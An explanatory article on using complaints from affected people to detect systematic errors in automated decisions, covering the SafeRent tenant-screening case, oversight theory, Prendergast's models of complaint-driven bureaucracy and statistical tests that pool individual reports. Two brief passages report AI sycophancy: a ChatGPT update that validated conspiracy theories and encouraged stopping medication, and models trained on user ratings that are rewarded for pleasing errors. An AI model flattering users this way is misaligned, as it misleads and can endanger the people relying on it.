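# How well complaints from affected people reveal errors in AI decisions

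## What a complaint channel is and the steps by which it catches an error

Automated systems help to decide who gets a flat, a loan, a welfare payment or a medical treatment, and some of their decisions are wrong. One way for an organisation to find these errors is to listen to the people affected. An *affected person* is someone who is the subject of an automated system's decision or who bears its result. A *complaint* is any report by an affected person that a decision or its handling was wrong, whether or not the person wants a different decision. An *appeal* is a complaint that formally asks the organisation to review one decision and change it. The *complaint channel* is the whole route from the person's experience to a correction of the system, not only the web form or telephone line. The errors worth catching are *systematic errors*, which are faults that recur across many decisions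 because of the system's design, data or rules. For example, a program that ignores a certain kind of income for every applicant has a systematic error, whereas a clerk who mistypes one applicant's income has made a single mistake.

### One refusal, followed through six steps

In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis, a security guard, tried to rent a flat in Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent. The management company, Metropolitan Management Group, screened applicants with SafeRent, a commercial product that turns credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and past evictions into a score between 200 and 800. Louis scored 324 and needed 443. According to the Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), SafeRent's 11-page report recommended declining her application but didn't explain the score.

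Louis later led a class action against both companies. *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, by the judge, Kelley (2023), sets out the plaintiffs' central allegation that the score takes no account of vouchers, although a voucher guarantees the landlord at least part of the rent. The case settled, so no court ruled on whether this made the scores wrong. If it did, the refusal could expose the fault only after six steps. Louis had to notice the harm, attribute it to the decision, and complain. The complaint then had to be recorded, aggregated with similar complaints, and acted on.

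Sociologists of law have long studied the first three steps. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, calls them naming (perceiving an injury), blaming (holding somebody responsible for it) and claiming (asking for a remedy). The other three steps happen inside organisations, mostly out of the complainant's sight.

Before people can complain, they have to notice the harm. Louis could hardly miss it, since she got a refusal by email and had no flat, but other applicants might. SafeRent lets landlords set a range of scores for acceptance "with conditions", and an applicant who should have been accepted outright could easily mistake the conditions for the normal terms. Some people never apply, so they have no refusal to complain about. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that joined the lawsuit, said it could not regularly encourage its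 clients to apply to landlords who used SafeRent, because leasing agents kept telling its staff that only applicants with good credit would pass. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, warned that many injuries that nobody perceives "have no hope of being recorded", and this is still the hardest loss to repair.

**Attributing.** The email told Louis that a third-party screening service had turned her down. Many people are told less, and duties to notify people exist largely to help with this step. Without the email, she might have blamed the landlord or her own credit card debt. Other refused tenants might have reason to suspect a score like hers, because such scores are common. In the survey behind TechEquity Collaborative's *Screened out of housing* (2024), answered by over 400 California landlords, almost two-thirds received screening reports with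 some AI-generated score or recommendation. But knowing that a machine took part does not settle whom to blame, and Metropolitan and SafeRent could each send a complainant to the other with some justification. Metropolitan pointed to the software. SafeRent's report showed that Metropolitan had set the threshold, and SafeRent's lawyers argued in court that the final decision belonged to the landlord. According to the plaintiffs, the landlords picked their thresholds without knowing how SafeRent calculated the scores.

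**Complaining.** Louis wrote back anyway. She sent references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years, as Bedayn reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (2024). The reply was, "We do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." Many people would not have written back at all. Louis had already given notice on her old home and had a granddaughter to look after, which left little time for writing letters.

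*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) lists the usual obstacles to appealing that earlier research found: no notice of the decision, a poor explanation of it, and too little information on how to appeal. It cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of those 230 had trouble, often because the platform gave no instructions for starting an appeal. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), which draws on interviews about land deeds near Chennai and affordable housing around Boston, concludes that clear information was necessary but not sufficient. Charity workers and lawyers did much of the work needed to make a challenge. No algorithm made the decisions in either place, so this is evidence about dealing with officials, but an algorithmic score seems unlikely to make a challenge easier.

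**Being recorded.** Once a complaint arrives, somebody has to write it down in a form that another person can use later. Louis's references went to the management company, which could not alter SafeRent's algorithm and had just told her that it took no appeals. A company in that position has little reason to keep a log of complaints. Unless somebody there passed her message on, SafeRent would not learn that a tenant who had paid her rent on time for 16 years had scored 324. A note that reads "applicant unhappy with refusal" would not help much, because it omits the score, the voucher and the rent record.

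**Being aggregated.** To one landlord, Louis was a single odd case. The pattern, if there was one, would be visible only to someone who compared refusals from many landlords by whether the applicant held a voucher. The affected person can't do this. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) notes that someone who suffers a harm can't know whether it is isolated or part of a pattern, and offers a statistical method for finding out from pooled reports.

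Organisations that hold all the complaints may not compare them either. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city where caseworkers use a rule-based program called Avola to assess who is eligible for welfare benefits. The city sorts complaints by department and then hands each one to the caseworker responsible for the case, so if ten caseworkers each received two similar complaints, none of them would see all twenty. The city's own fundamental rights assessment of Avola contained no error metrics. When asked about them, staff had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. De Troya and colleagues found no violation of rights and do not claim to have found a systematic error in Avola, but they argue that the city could have one and not know.

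**Being acted on.** SafeRent eventually changed its product. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the settlement provides up to $2.275 million in total and bars SafeRent for at least five years from using the score to recommend "approve" or "decline" for voucher holders, unless civil rights experts have validated the model. The court approved the settlement on 20 November 2024, three and a half years after the refusal. SafeRent admitted no fault and said that litigation was time-consuming and expensive, so it acted without agreeing that there had been an error.

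The ordinary route failed when Metropolitan rejected the appeal, but a class action succeeded. One of the two classes in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers all Black and Hispanic voucher users in the state who lost out on housing because of their SafeRent score after 25 May 2020. Members did not need to have complained to anyone. The Guardian reports that this class has more than 400 people, including the two named plaintiffs, Louis and Monica Douglas.

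### Twenty records from a thousand errors

The following example uses invented figures only to show how to count the errors lost along the way. A system decides wrongly about 1,000 people.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | | 1,000 people |
| Noticing a harm | 50% | 500 people |
| Attributing it to the decision | 40% | 200 people |
| Complaining | 20% | 40 people |
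| Being recorded in usable form | 50% | 20 records |

None of these shares looks very low, but because they multiply, 98% of the errors are lost before anyone looks for a pattern. For the same reason, doubling any one share doubles the final count, whether the improvement is a clearer refusal letter or a better database. The exception is when another share is zero. For example, if nobody notices the harm, a better complaint form will still collect no complaints.

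The number of recorded complaints is also a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose a second invented system decides wrongly about only 100 people, but in a way that all of them notice. If 80% of them blame the decision, half of those complain and staff record half of the complaints, the result is again 20 records, even though the first system wronged ten times as many people. Anyone estimating an error rate from complaints needs another source for these shares, and usually doesn't have one.

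Detection requires much less than measurement, however. If one analyst receives all 20 records and 15 of them mention a housing voucher, the analyst has a very good reason to check how the system treats vouchers, even without an estimate of the total. If the same 20 records are spread across 20 landlords, nobody has a reason to check. The fifth step is therefore more important than its place near the end of the list suggests.

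The table leaves out people who complain about correct decisions, although their complaints are mixed in with the rest. It also shows fixed shares, whereas Felstiner and colleagues describe the early stages as unstable and reactive. For example, a newspaper story about one refused tenant can lead many others to look again at their own refusals.

### Redress and information are different jobs

Monica Douglas also held a voucher, and a different landlord turned her down after a SafeRent screening. She appealed with the help of a local housing advocacy group, and the landlord accepted her as a tenant. But the landlord had only made an exception to the score, which stayed as it was, so her appeal changed nothing for the next voucher holder.

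A complaint can get *redress*, meaning a remedy for one person, and it can supply information about the system. A channel can do the first without the second, though people tend to assume that the two go together. A landlord who quietly grants every well-argued appeal may even remove the pressure that would have exposed the fault in the system.

Much of the thinking about AI and appeals concerns redress. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. The submissions disagreed about what "contestability", the ability to challenge a decision, is, but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises the procedure that Lyons and colleagues describe. It starts with a decision, a notice of it and a notice of the right to contest it, followed by an explanation,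 a way to lodge the challenge and a review. The review concerns that one decision, and no step requires anyone to compare it with others.

Computer scientists have developed another remedy, *algorithmic recourse*, a method for showing refused applicants what to change to succeed next time, such as how much more income they would need to get a loan. This may help the applicant, but it provides no information about errors because it is based on the assumption that the decision was correct.

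What a reporting system can reveal depends heavily on its design, as two American examples show. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, runs a public database of complaints about banks and other financial firms. It passes each complaint to the firm concerned, which has to respond. Officials use VAERS, the national system for reports of side effects after vaccination, to look across many reports for side effects that occur more often than expected. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw this comparison in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. They note that academics have found troubling trends by analysing the bank complaints together, although the database's main procedure isn't designed to find them. They want something like VAERS for AI systems, and know of no public version in mainstream use.

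### What complaints add to tests and audits

Errors can also be found without complaints, and for many errors other methods work better. Before release, developers can test a system on cases to which they know the right answer. Once it is in use, the operator can have staff check a sample of decisions against the files. Outside auditors can submit test applications or, if they get access, compare outcomes across groups. All of these methods can catch errors that no affected person has noticed, and a proper sample also gives an error rate, which complaints do not.

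Other checks share a weakness, because somebody has to decide beforehand what to check and what to check it against. The affected person often knows things that are in nobody's file. Jacobin's *Artificial Intelligence Is Driving Discrimination in the Housing Market* (2023) describes how a Californian senior living community rejected Chris Robinson, 75, after a screening program gave him a low score. The program had wrongly linked him to the littering conviction of a 33-year-old namesake in Texas, a state where Robinson had never lived. A quality checker who compared the decision with the file would have found no error, because the file itself was wrong. Robinson could see the mistake as soon as he learnt of the conviction. He got the record corrected but, according to his lawsuit, still lost the flat and the application fee.

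One complaint is not enough to determine whether that error was a one-off mix-up or a systematic fault in how the program matched names. When reporters at The Markup found errors in tenant screening reports, the industry's trade group said the errors were not evidence of any systemic problem. The reporters could not check this because the screening companies do not provide their error rates.

Complaints can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, which Dai and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". Their example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained online that the new version validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem before release, and it withdrew the update about a week later. Testers who try to break a system before launch might also find such failures, but there are few of them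 and they work from their own ideas of what could go wrong, while millions of people use the system in their own varied circumstances.

People complain about errors that hurt them, so a complaint channel is unlikely to catch errors in their favor. For example, a tenant whom SafeRent scored too generously has no reason to complain.

The less obvious limit is that affected people may not understand how a decision was made. Neither Louis nor her landlord knew how SafeRent had arrived at her score of 324. She could see that the score was bad and that it didn't fit with her 16 years of paid rent. That was enough for her to complain, but not to identify what was wrong with the score. Perhaps she didn't need to, since someone else can look for the cause once the complaints are in.

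To complain, a person has to see a bad result. The central question about complaints as a check on AI is whether she must also understand the reasoning behind that result, and the answer probably varies with the decision. A tenant can check a refusal against her own rent book, but a patient may have nothing comparable when a system advises against a treatment. If her health then gets worse, she sees a bad result but cannot easily tell whether the advice or the disease caused it.

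## Theories of oversight by complaint

Political scientists studied a similar problem long before anyone scored tenants by computer. The US Congress writes laws and leaves agencies to carry them out, but it can't watch every decision they make. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In *police patrol* oversight, Congress looks for violations itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In *fire alarm* oversight, it waits for the people harmed by a violation to report it, and its main job is to make sure they can. The tools for this include access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. A complaint channel is a form of fire alarm oversight, and a random check of decided cases is a form of police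 patrol oversight.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to patrol rather little, though many observers concluded that it had lost control of the agencies. Patrols are expensive, and most of the decisions they examine turn out to be fine. Congress can afford to patrol only a small sample, so it misses many violations that voters care about. With fire alarms, the people who complain bear much of the cost. Voters also give politicians credit for fixing their grievances, but hardly any for audits they have never heard of. Bawn adds in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the prospect of an alarm deters some misbehaviour.

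Low cost and political credit benefit the overseer but don't help find errors. The argument relevant to detection is that a patrol only samples decisions, while affected people are present at every one. This is an advantage only if those people notice the error and report it.

People harmed by a decision often don't complain. A large company will report a ruling that costs it millions, but 10,000 people who each lose a little may never find out about one another, and none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer. Congress can make it easier for particular groups to reach an agency, which Bawn describes as a way for Congress to help the interests it favours. The drawback is that groups without allies in Congress may stay silent. Bawn also considers it a problem that the people who complain are, by definition, interested parties.

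Fire-alarm oversight also tends to start late. According to Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016), it begins when something has gone badly wrong, usually after the problem has made headlines and surprised Congress. An automated system can repeat the same error thousands of times before then.

### A thousand decisions seen through complaints

Fire-alarm oversight would miss errors in people's favour even if every victim complained at once. Suppose an office decides 1,000 applications for a benefit. It approves 500 and refuses 500, and makes 50 errors in each group. Half of the wrongly refused applicants complain, and nobody else does. The manager, who sees only complaints, investigates all 25 and finds them all justified.

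The office gets 10% of its decisions wrong and errs equally often in both directions, but he would probably conclude that it gets 2.5% wrong and is too strict. If he learned from a survey that half of the wrongly refused applicants stay silent, he could double his count and get the correct figure of 50 wrong refusals. But he would still count no wrong approvals, because he has no complaints about them to multiply.

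So he lowers the score applicants need for approval. The table shows what might happen if he keeps doing this, again with invented figures.

| Score needed | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | All errors | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Lower | 30 | 90 | 120 | 15 |
| Lower still | 10 | 200 | 210 | 5 |
| None (everyone approved) | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Each row looks better to the manager than the one above it. His first change cuts complaints by 40% but raises the number of errors from 100 to 120. By the last row, nobody complains and half the decisions are wrong.

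The first change spares 20 people a wrong refusal but adds 40 wrong approvals, so it is worth making if a wrong refusal does more than twice as much harm as a wrong approval. That could easily be true if a refusal leaves a family without food and an approval costs the taxpayer a small sum. But the manager can't make the comparison, because complaints reveal only the change in wrong refusals.

In a small patrol, he could check 100 of the original 500 approvals at random. He would find about ten wrong ones and could estimate that there were about 50 in total. Some organisations learn about wrong approvals without looking for them. A lender discovers many of its own when borrowers stop paying, but default figures leave out the good borrowers it turned away, and complaints cover those errors. A welfare office has no signal comparable to defaults, so if it relies on complaints, it needs to check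 its approvals as well.

### Officials who want to avoid complaints

The manager in the example makes an honest mistake, but an official whose career suffers when people complain has a reason to approve too many applications deliberately. The economist Canice Prendergast, who has studied this incentive for over two decades, sets up a model with an applicant, an official and a supervisor in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003). The official decides whether to grant a benefit and is more likely to be right if she makes an effort. The applicant knows the correct decision and can complain. The supervisor doesn't know it unless he pays for an investigation, which always finds the truth. If the investigation shows that the official was wrong, he corrects the decision and penalises her.

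First suppose that the applicant wants the correct decision, whatever it is. He complains about every error and nothing else, so the supervisor need only investigate complaints. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) gives the example of an Amazon parcel. Customers complain when a parcel doesn't arrive, so if Amazon hears nothing, the parcel has arrived.

Now suppose that the applicant wants the benefit whether or not he qualifies. He complains if the official wrongly refuses him and keeps quiet if she wrongly approves him, so the supervisor can no longer take silence as good news. The official's incentives change too. Suppose she believes that an applicant doesn't qualify, and that her beliefs are right with probability *q*. Let *C* be the chance that the supervisor investigates a complaint about a refusal, and *A* the chance that he investigates an approval that nobody complained about. If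 she refuses, she gets into trouble only if she is wrong and the supervisor investigates, which has probability (1 − *q*) × *C*. If she approves against her own judgement, she gets into trouble if her judgement was right and the supervisor happens to check, which has probability *q* × *A*. She will therefore refuse honestly only if

(1 − *q*) × *C* ≤ *q* × *A*.

For example, suppose she is right 90% of the time, and the supervisor investigates every complaint and 5% of approvals. An honest refusal then carries a 10% risk of a penalty, but giving in carries only a 4.5% risk, so she gives in. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because it makes both choices worse in the same proportion. The supervisor could instead check at least 11.1% of approvals or investigate at most 45% of complaints.

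Prendergast shows that when efficient checking would tempt the official to give in to applicants, the supervisor has two options. He can abandon penalties, which removes her reason to give in but also her reason to make an effort. Or he can keep penalties, check more approvals than their error rate alone would justify, and deliberately leave some justified complaints uninvestigated. He may also let decisions take longer, since an official who is surer of her facts has less to fear from a complaint. The result resembles the slow, unresponsive bureaucracy that people often complain about, and applicants get fewer approvals than they would if the official could be trusted to refuse honestly.

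An *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that an organisation changes on review. A low rate does not prove that most complaints were unfounded. In Prendergast's model, every complaint is justified, yet a supervisor who does his job well still leaves some decisions unchanged.

Prendergast's illustration assumes that doubling the share of cases investigated quadruples the cost. Under that assumption, about 30% of justified complaints would be ignored if the official's judgement were only slightly better than a coin toss, and about 1% if she were right 90% of the time. The model can therefore describe a serious failure or a negligible one, depending on the official's accuracy, which has to be measured.

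Some of the model's assumptions also favour complaints. It assumes that applicants know the correct decision, but patients often don't, and they may be unable to judge a treatment even after receiving it (economists call such a service a *credence good*). It also assumes that investigations never go wrong, so nobody gains from an unfounded complaint. Another assumption, that only the applicant can complain, works against complaints. Prendergast accepts that this is unrealistic where a wrong approval hurts somebody who knows about it, such as a crime victim who sees the suspect go free. He thinks the model fits best where the losers are uninformed or unorganised, like the taxpayers who fund a benefit.

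The manager who sets a scoring program's threshold has a career to protect, unlike the program itself. Developers can create a similar incentive in an AI model by training it on user ratings, since an error that pleases the user earns a good rating.

### "Drive and wave" in Los Angeles

Prendergast tested his ideas on the Los Angeles Police Department, where officers make decisions about suspects. A suspect is very unlikely to complain that an officer failed to arrest him. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (2001), Prendergast found that officers appeared to have responded to closer oversight by doing less to fight crime. He later called this work preliminary and short of data, and *Drive and Wave* covers a longer period.

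In 1998, after a corruption scandal in its Rampart division, the Los Angeles Police Department began sending every complaint against an officer to its Internal Affairs Division. The number of complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department dismissed 60 officers that year, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997. Officers could not get a promotion or transfer while a complaint was open, and the average investigation took 8.8 months in 1999. In November 2002, with thousands of cases waiting, the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, but it didn't publicise the change.

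Between 1998 and 2002, arrests per recorded crime fell by 40%. By 2006 the rate had returned to its old level. Officers described driving past trouble instead of stopping, which they called "drive and wave". At the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and did not change its complaint rules, the rate changed by no more than 4% over the same years. In a 2003 survey, over 90% of Los Angeles police officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept them from being proactive.

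The timing and the comparison with the sheriff make this fairly good evidence that officers withdrew effort, but weaker evidence of how much. When Prendergast compared individual police stations for serious crimes, the average fall between 1999 and 2002 was 25.7%, or 12% when he gave more weight to the more common crimes. Both averages are well below 40%, though they include 1999, before most officers had reacted.

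Prendergast's theory predicts that officers would find drug offences the easiest to ignore, because these usually have no victim who could complain about a missing arrest. But drug arrests fell only slightly more than other arrests, and Prendergast found no strong pattern when he compared stations. He takes this as a sign that victims had little influence over officers in any kind of case. That is plausible, since victims can rarely tell whether an officer has investigated properly, but it means the comparison gives his theory little independent support.

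Other explanations are possible. Arrests in Los Angeles had dropped before the 1998 rule, from 289,000 in 1990–91 to 189,000 by the middle of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Ties Drop in Arrests to New Style of Policing*. The recovery may be due to William Bratton, who took over as chief in October 2002, a few weeks before the complaint rules changed. Prendergast does not discuss the new chief among his alternative explanations. Some of the jump in complaints may reflect better recording. The department's inspector general, Katherine Mader, had called its earlier complaint statistics "almost meaningless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s Claim of Progress Questioned*.

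Fewer arrests are not always a loss. Prendergast points out that some arrests depend on excessive force, and that people disagree about how much force is justified. After the department relaxed its rules, the use of force per serious crime rose by 35%. Pressure from complaints may therefore have prevented some abuse as well as some useful police work, and it is impossible to tell from arrest figures how much of each it prevented.

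The department's later conduct fits the 2003 model better than the arrest figures do. Complaints never fell below 5,000 a year after 2002, but they had much less effect. From 2007 to 2009, the department upheld none of 800 complaints of racial profiling. Some may have been unfounded, but it would be surprising if all 800 were. The stated reason for the new rules was the backlog, so the department may have become unresponsive in the way Prendergast describes without intending this to stop "drive and wave".

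He suggests giving victims more influence or having supervisors check unsolved cases at random. The random checks are a "police patrol" in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and they would catch an officer who drives past a crime even if nobody complains.

The Los Angeles percentages can't be applied directly to a benefits office or a lender. A police officer can avoid complaints by not stopping people, but a caseworker has to decide every application, so pressure from complaints should lead her to approve more applications rather than do less work. Predicting how many more requires knowing how often her judgement is right, how many wrongly refused people complain, what it costs to check an approval and how much a complaint damages her career. Prendergast's model takes these quantities as given, so they have to come from data.

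## Statistical tests that turn individual reports into evidence of systematic error

Complaints can supply some of this data, but only if someone compares the people who complained with everyone who could have. Suppose a regulator receives 20 complaints about a lender, 12 of them from women. If women made 60% of the loan applications, their share of the complaints matches their share of the applicants. But if they made only 30%, they are complaining at twice the rate their share of applications would predict, and the regulator has a reason to look at how the lender treats them. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, by Dai, Gradu, Raji and Recht, turns this comparison into a formal test.

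The test uses a database of reports about one system. Reports arrive one at a time, and each records which groups the person belongs to. The database's administrator also has to know each group's share of the *reference population*, meaning everyone who could have reported. For a lender, this is everyone who applied for a loan. The groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and her co-authors mention batches of a medicine, and a database on tenant screening could treat voucher holders as a group if someone recorded who had a voucher.

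Even a large number of reports can't show a risk without a reference population. McCormick (2026), in *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults*, describes a study of hepatitis reports in VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, which found that reports about children were more often serious than those about adults. But the data did not include the number of doses given, so the study could not show whether any vaccine makes hepatitis more likely.

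### From shares of reports to risk of harm

A group's *overrepresentation* is its share of the reports divided by its share of the reference population. But the regulator wants to know the group's *relative risk*, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. The *report-to-incidence ratio* connects the two. It is the number of reports from a group divided by the number of harms the group suffered, and it can be higher than 1 because it counts every report, including those from people the system treated correctly.

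The number of reports per member of a group equals the harms per member times the reports per harm. Dividing this by the same product for the whole population gives

overrepresentation = relative risk × relative reporting,

where relative reporting is the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the population's.

The administrator can calculate the left-hand side from the database, but can't determine the two factors on the right from reports alone. The paper's Proposition 3.2 therefore assumes an upper limit on relative reporting. If a group's relative reporting is at most *b*, and its overrepresentation is at least *β*, then its relative risk is at least *β*/*b*. For example, suppose no group's report-to-incidence ratio exceeds the average by more than 25%, so *b* = 1.25. A group with an overrepresentation of 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means it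 suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit. If a group's ratio could be 75% above average, the same reports would be compatible with no extra harm.

The paper also shows how to estimate a group's absolute rate of harm, which requires stronger assumptions. Suppose a group submits 1.5 times as many reports per person as the population does. If its unharmed members report at the population's average rate and its harmed members report at twice that rate, then half of the group was harmed.

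### A bet on every report

The first few reports may come mostly from one group by chance. An ordinary significance test accounts for this, but only if the researcher fixed the number of reports in advance. An administrator who runs the test after every report and stops at the first significant result will raise far more false alarms than the test's stated error rate suggests. She needs a *sequential test*, which remains valid however often she checks the data.

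The paper compares three sequential tests and finds that one based on betting offers the best balance of speed and reliability. Imagine that the administrator starts with $1 for each group and bets that the group files more than *β* times its share of reports. Take a group with 10% of the applicants and set *β* at 1.5, so that she is betting on more than 15% of the reports. After each report, her money is multiplied by

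1 + *λ*(*x* − *βμ*),

where *μ* is the group's share of the applicants, *λ* is the size of her stake, and *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of 0.4, a report from the group multiplies her money by 1.34, and any other report multiplies it by 0.94. If the group files exactly 15% of the reports, these average out at 1, so she can't expect to gain. If it files 20%, the average is 1.02 and her money tends to grow. She can change her stake between reports, but must set it before she sees the next one.

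A gambler with no advantage is unlikely to get rich. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that her $1 ever reaches $400 is at most 1 in 400, however long she plays. If she tracks 20 groups and flags one only when its money reaches $400, her chance of ever flagging any group wrongly is at most 20 in 400, or 5%. In the paper's notation, she keeps a running total of logarithms,

*ω*ₜ = *ω*ₜ₋₁ + ln(1 + *λ*ₜ(*x*ₜ − *βμ*)),

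and flags the group when *ω*ₜ reaches ln(*N*/*α*), where *N* is the number of groups and *α* is the chance of a false alarm that she is willing to accept.

With the best fixed stake, it would take about 660 reports to flag a group that makes up 10% of applicants and files 20% of reports. A group with 1% of applicants and 2% of reports is just as overrepresented, but flagging it would take about 7,800 reports. Small minorities may therefore wait much longer than large groups for anyone to detect the same degree of harm.

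The 5% limit also covers only mistaken findings of overrepresentation. If a group complains more than others but suffers no extra harm, the test will flag it, and this won't count as a mistake because the group is overrepresented among the complaints.

### Real vaccine reports and simulated mortgage complaints

Dai and her co-authors tried the tests on two datasets. The first came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run together. As McCormick explains, VAERS accepts reports from patients, health professionals, manufacturers and the public, whether or not they believe the vaccine caused the problem.

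The researchers replayed reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. With *β* at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which VAERS had received by 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Even with *β* at 3, it flagged the young men after only 80 reports.

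Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. One of the best known, by Oster and colleagues, used reports up to August 2021, and the test could plausibly have pointed to the right group months earlier. But the researchers who ran the test knew which illness to look for. They suggest that an administrator at the time could have got the idea to look for it from case studies that doctors published in early 2021. In that case, doctors would have discovered the side effect, and the test would have shown who was most at risk.

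The choice of *β* also limits what the flag proves. The researchers assumed that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. Under that assumption, a flag at *β* = 2 shows that some of the young men's reports reflect real harm, but it doesn't show how much harm there was.

The second demonstration used simulated complaints and real records of 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders. The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy *debt-to-income ratio*, meaning that debt payments took up a manageable share of their income. The records include this ratio, so the researchers could check whether rates of harm really differed among the 115 groups, which were defined by race, sex and age.

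They tried three patterns of complaining. In the first, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those with the weakest finances did. In the second, every refused applicant complained. The third reversed the first, so those with the weakest finances complained most. The table gives the betting test's average results, with ranges that cover all three patterns.

| *β* | Simulated reports before the first flag | True relative risk of the flagged group |
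|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 403 to 638 | 1.65 to 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 718 to 1,542 | 1.68 to 1.77 |
| 1.6 | 1,688 to 4,157 | 1.71 to 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 4,629 to 16,425 | 1.76 to 1.98 |

On average, the groups the test flagged first fared much worse than the population, even when most complaints came from people with weak finances. A faster test did less well. With *β* at 1.6 and the reversed pattern, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

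The waiting times are less encouraging than the right-hand column. If the three lenders' applicants sent in 2,000 complaints a year, the betting test would take two to four months at *β* = 1.2 and two to eight years at *β* = 1.8. The paper recommends that an administrator start with a low *β* and raise it later, which doesn't invalidate the result. This gives her an early warning, but she has to make a stricter assumption about reporting to conclude that the group suffers extra harm.

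The simulations also favored the test in one respect. A refused applicant's chance of complaining depended only on their finances, so two people with the same finances were equally likely to complain whatever their race, sex or age. The researchers never simulated a group that suffers more harm but, for reasons other than finances, is less likely to complain.

### Errors that leave every share unchanged

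The test could miss such a group. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 1,000 of them from one minority. The lender wrongly refuses 400 applicants, including 80 from the minority, so the minority's error rate is 8% and the average is 4%. The regulator receives 100 complaints, one for every four wrong refusals, but only ten come from the minority, one for every eight of its wrong refusals. The minority looks normal because it makes up 10% of both applicants and complainants. Its relative risk of 2 and its relative reporting of one half multiply to 1.

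Waiting for more reports doesn't help. After 100,000 complaints, the minority's share would still be 10%, and the regulator would only be more certain of that figure. The example is plausible, since researchers have measured large differences in who reports problems.

An error that affects every group equally doesn't show up either. If a faulty update doubles everyone's risk of a wrong refusal, complaints may double too, but each group's share of them stays the same. The regulator can catch this by comparing the number of complaints before and after the update, much as officials do with vaccine reports.

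Comparing totals over time has the opposite weakness, because a change in reporting can look like a change in harm. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes an American government plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects. The payments could increase reports even if the vaccines are as safe as before. If reporting rose by the same proportion in every group, each group's share of the reports would not change. It therefore makes sense to track both totals and shares, although neither would reveal a long-standing error that affects everyone equally.

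### Who would collect the reports

A test of this kind needs an organisation to run it. Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting* for AI systems, in which people report specific experiences with one particular system, and an administrator pools the reports over time to evaluate that system and acts on certain results. As of June 2026, they still knew of no public version in mainstream use. Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they have no reference population to compare the reports with.

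The administrator could be the system's developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix it, but it can also ignore or hide bad results. A customer can't rewrite the system but can complain to the supplier or change how its staff use it. An outsider can apply legal or public pressure, but it may know little beyond what the reports contain and may run out of money.

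Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied doctors' written feedback on an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors at a large American hospital system used the scribe in 50,123 appointments. The researchers grouped the feedback by topic. After excluding comments such as requests for new features, they found that 18.5% of the rest concerned medication errors, including wrong drug names and doses, which could harm patients.

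The feedback doesn't show how often the scribe makes such errors, because doctors left written comments on only 467 appointments, less than 1% of the total, and 415 of the 470 doctors left none. The researchers point out that a doctor may simply correct the notes without reporting the error. The reports also came from doctors, although patients would suffer the consequences. That may be an advantage, because the doctor was in the room and knows what dose she prescribed, but she could easily overlook a mistake in the patient's account of his history.

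Problems with notes on sleep medicine made up 17.2% of the safety feedback, apparently because a single sleep specialist wrote so much of it. An administrator who treated each comment as independent evidence might conclude that the scribe was unusually bad at writing sleep medicine notes. Counting each doctor once would avoid this but leave only 55 reports.

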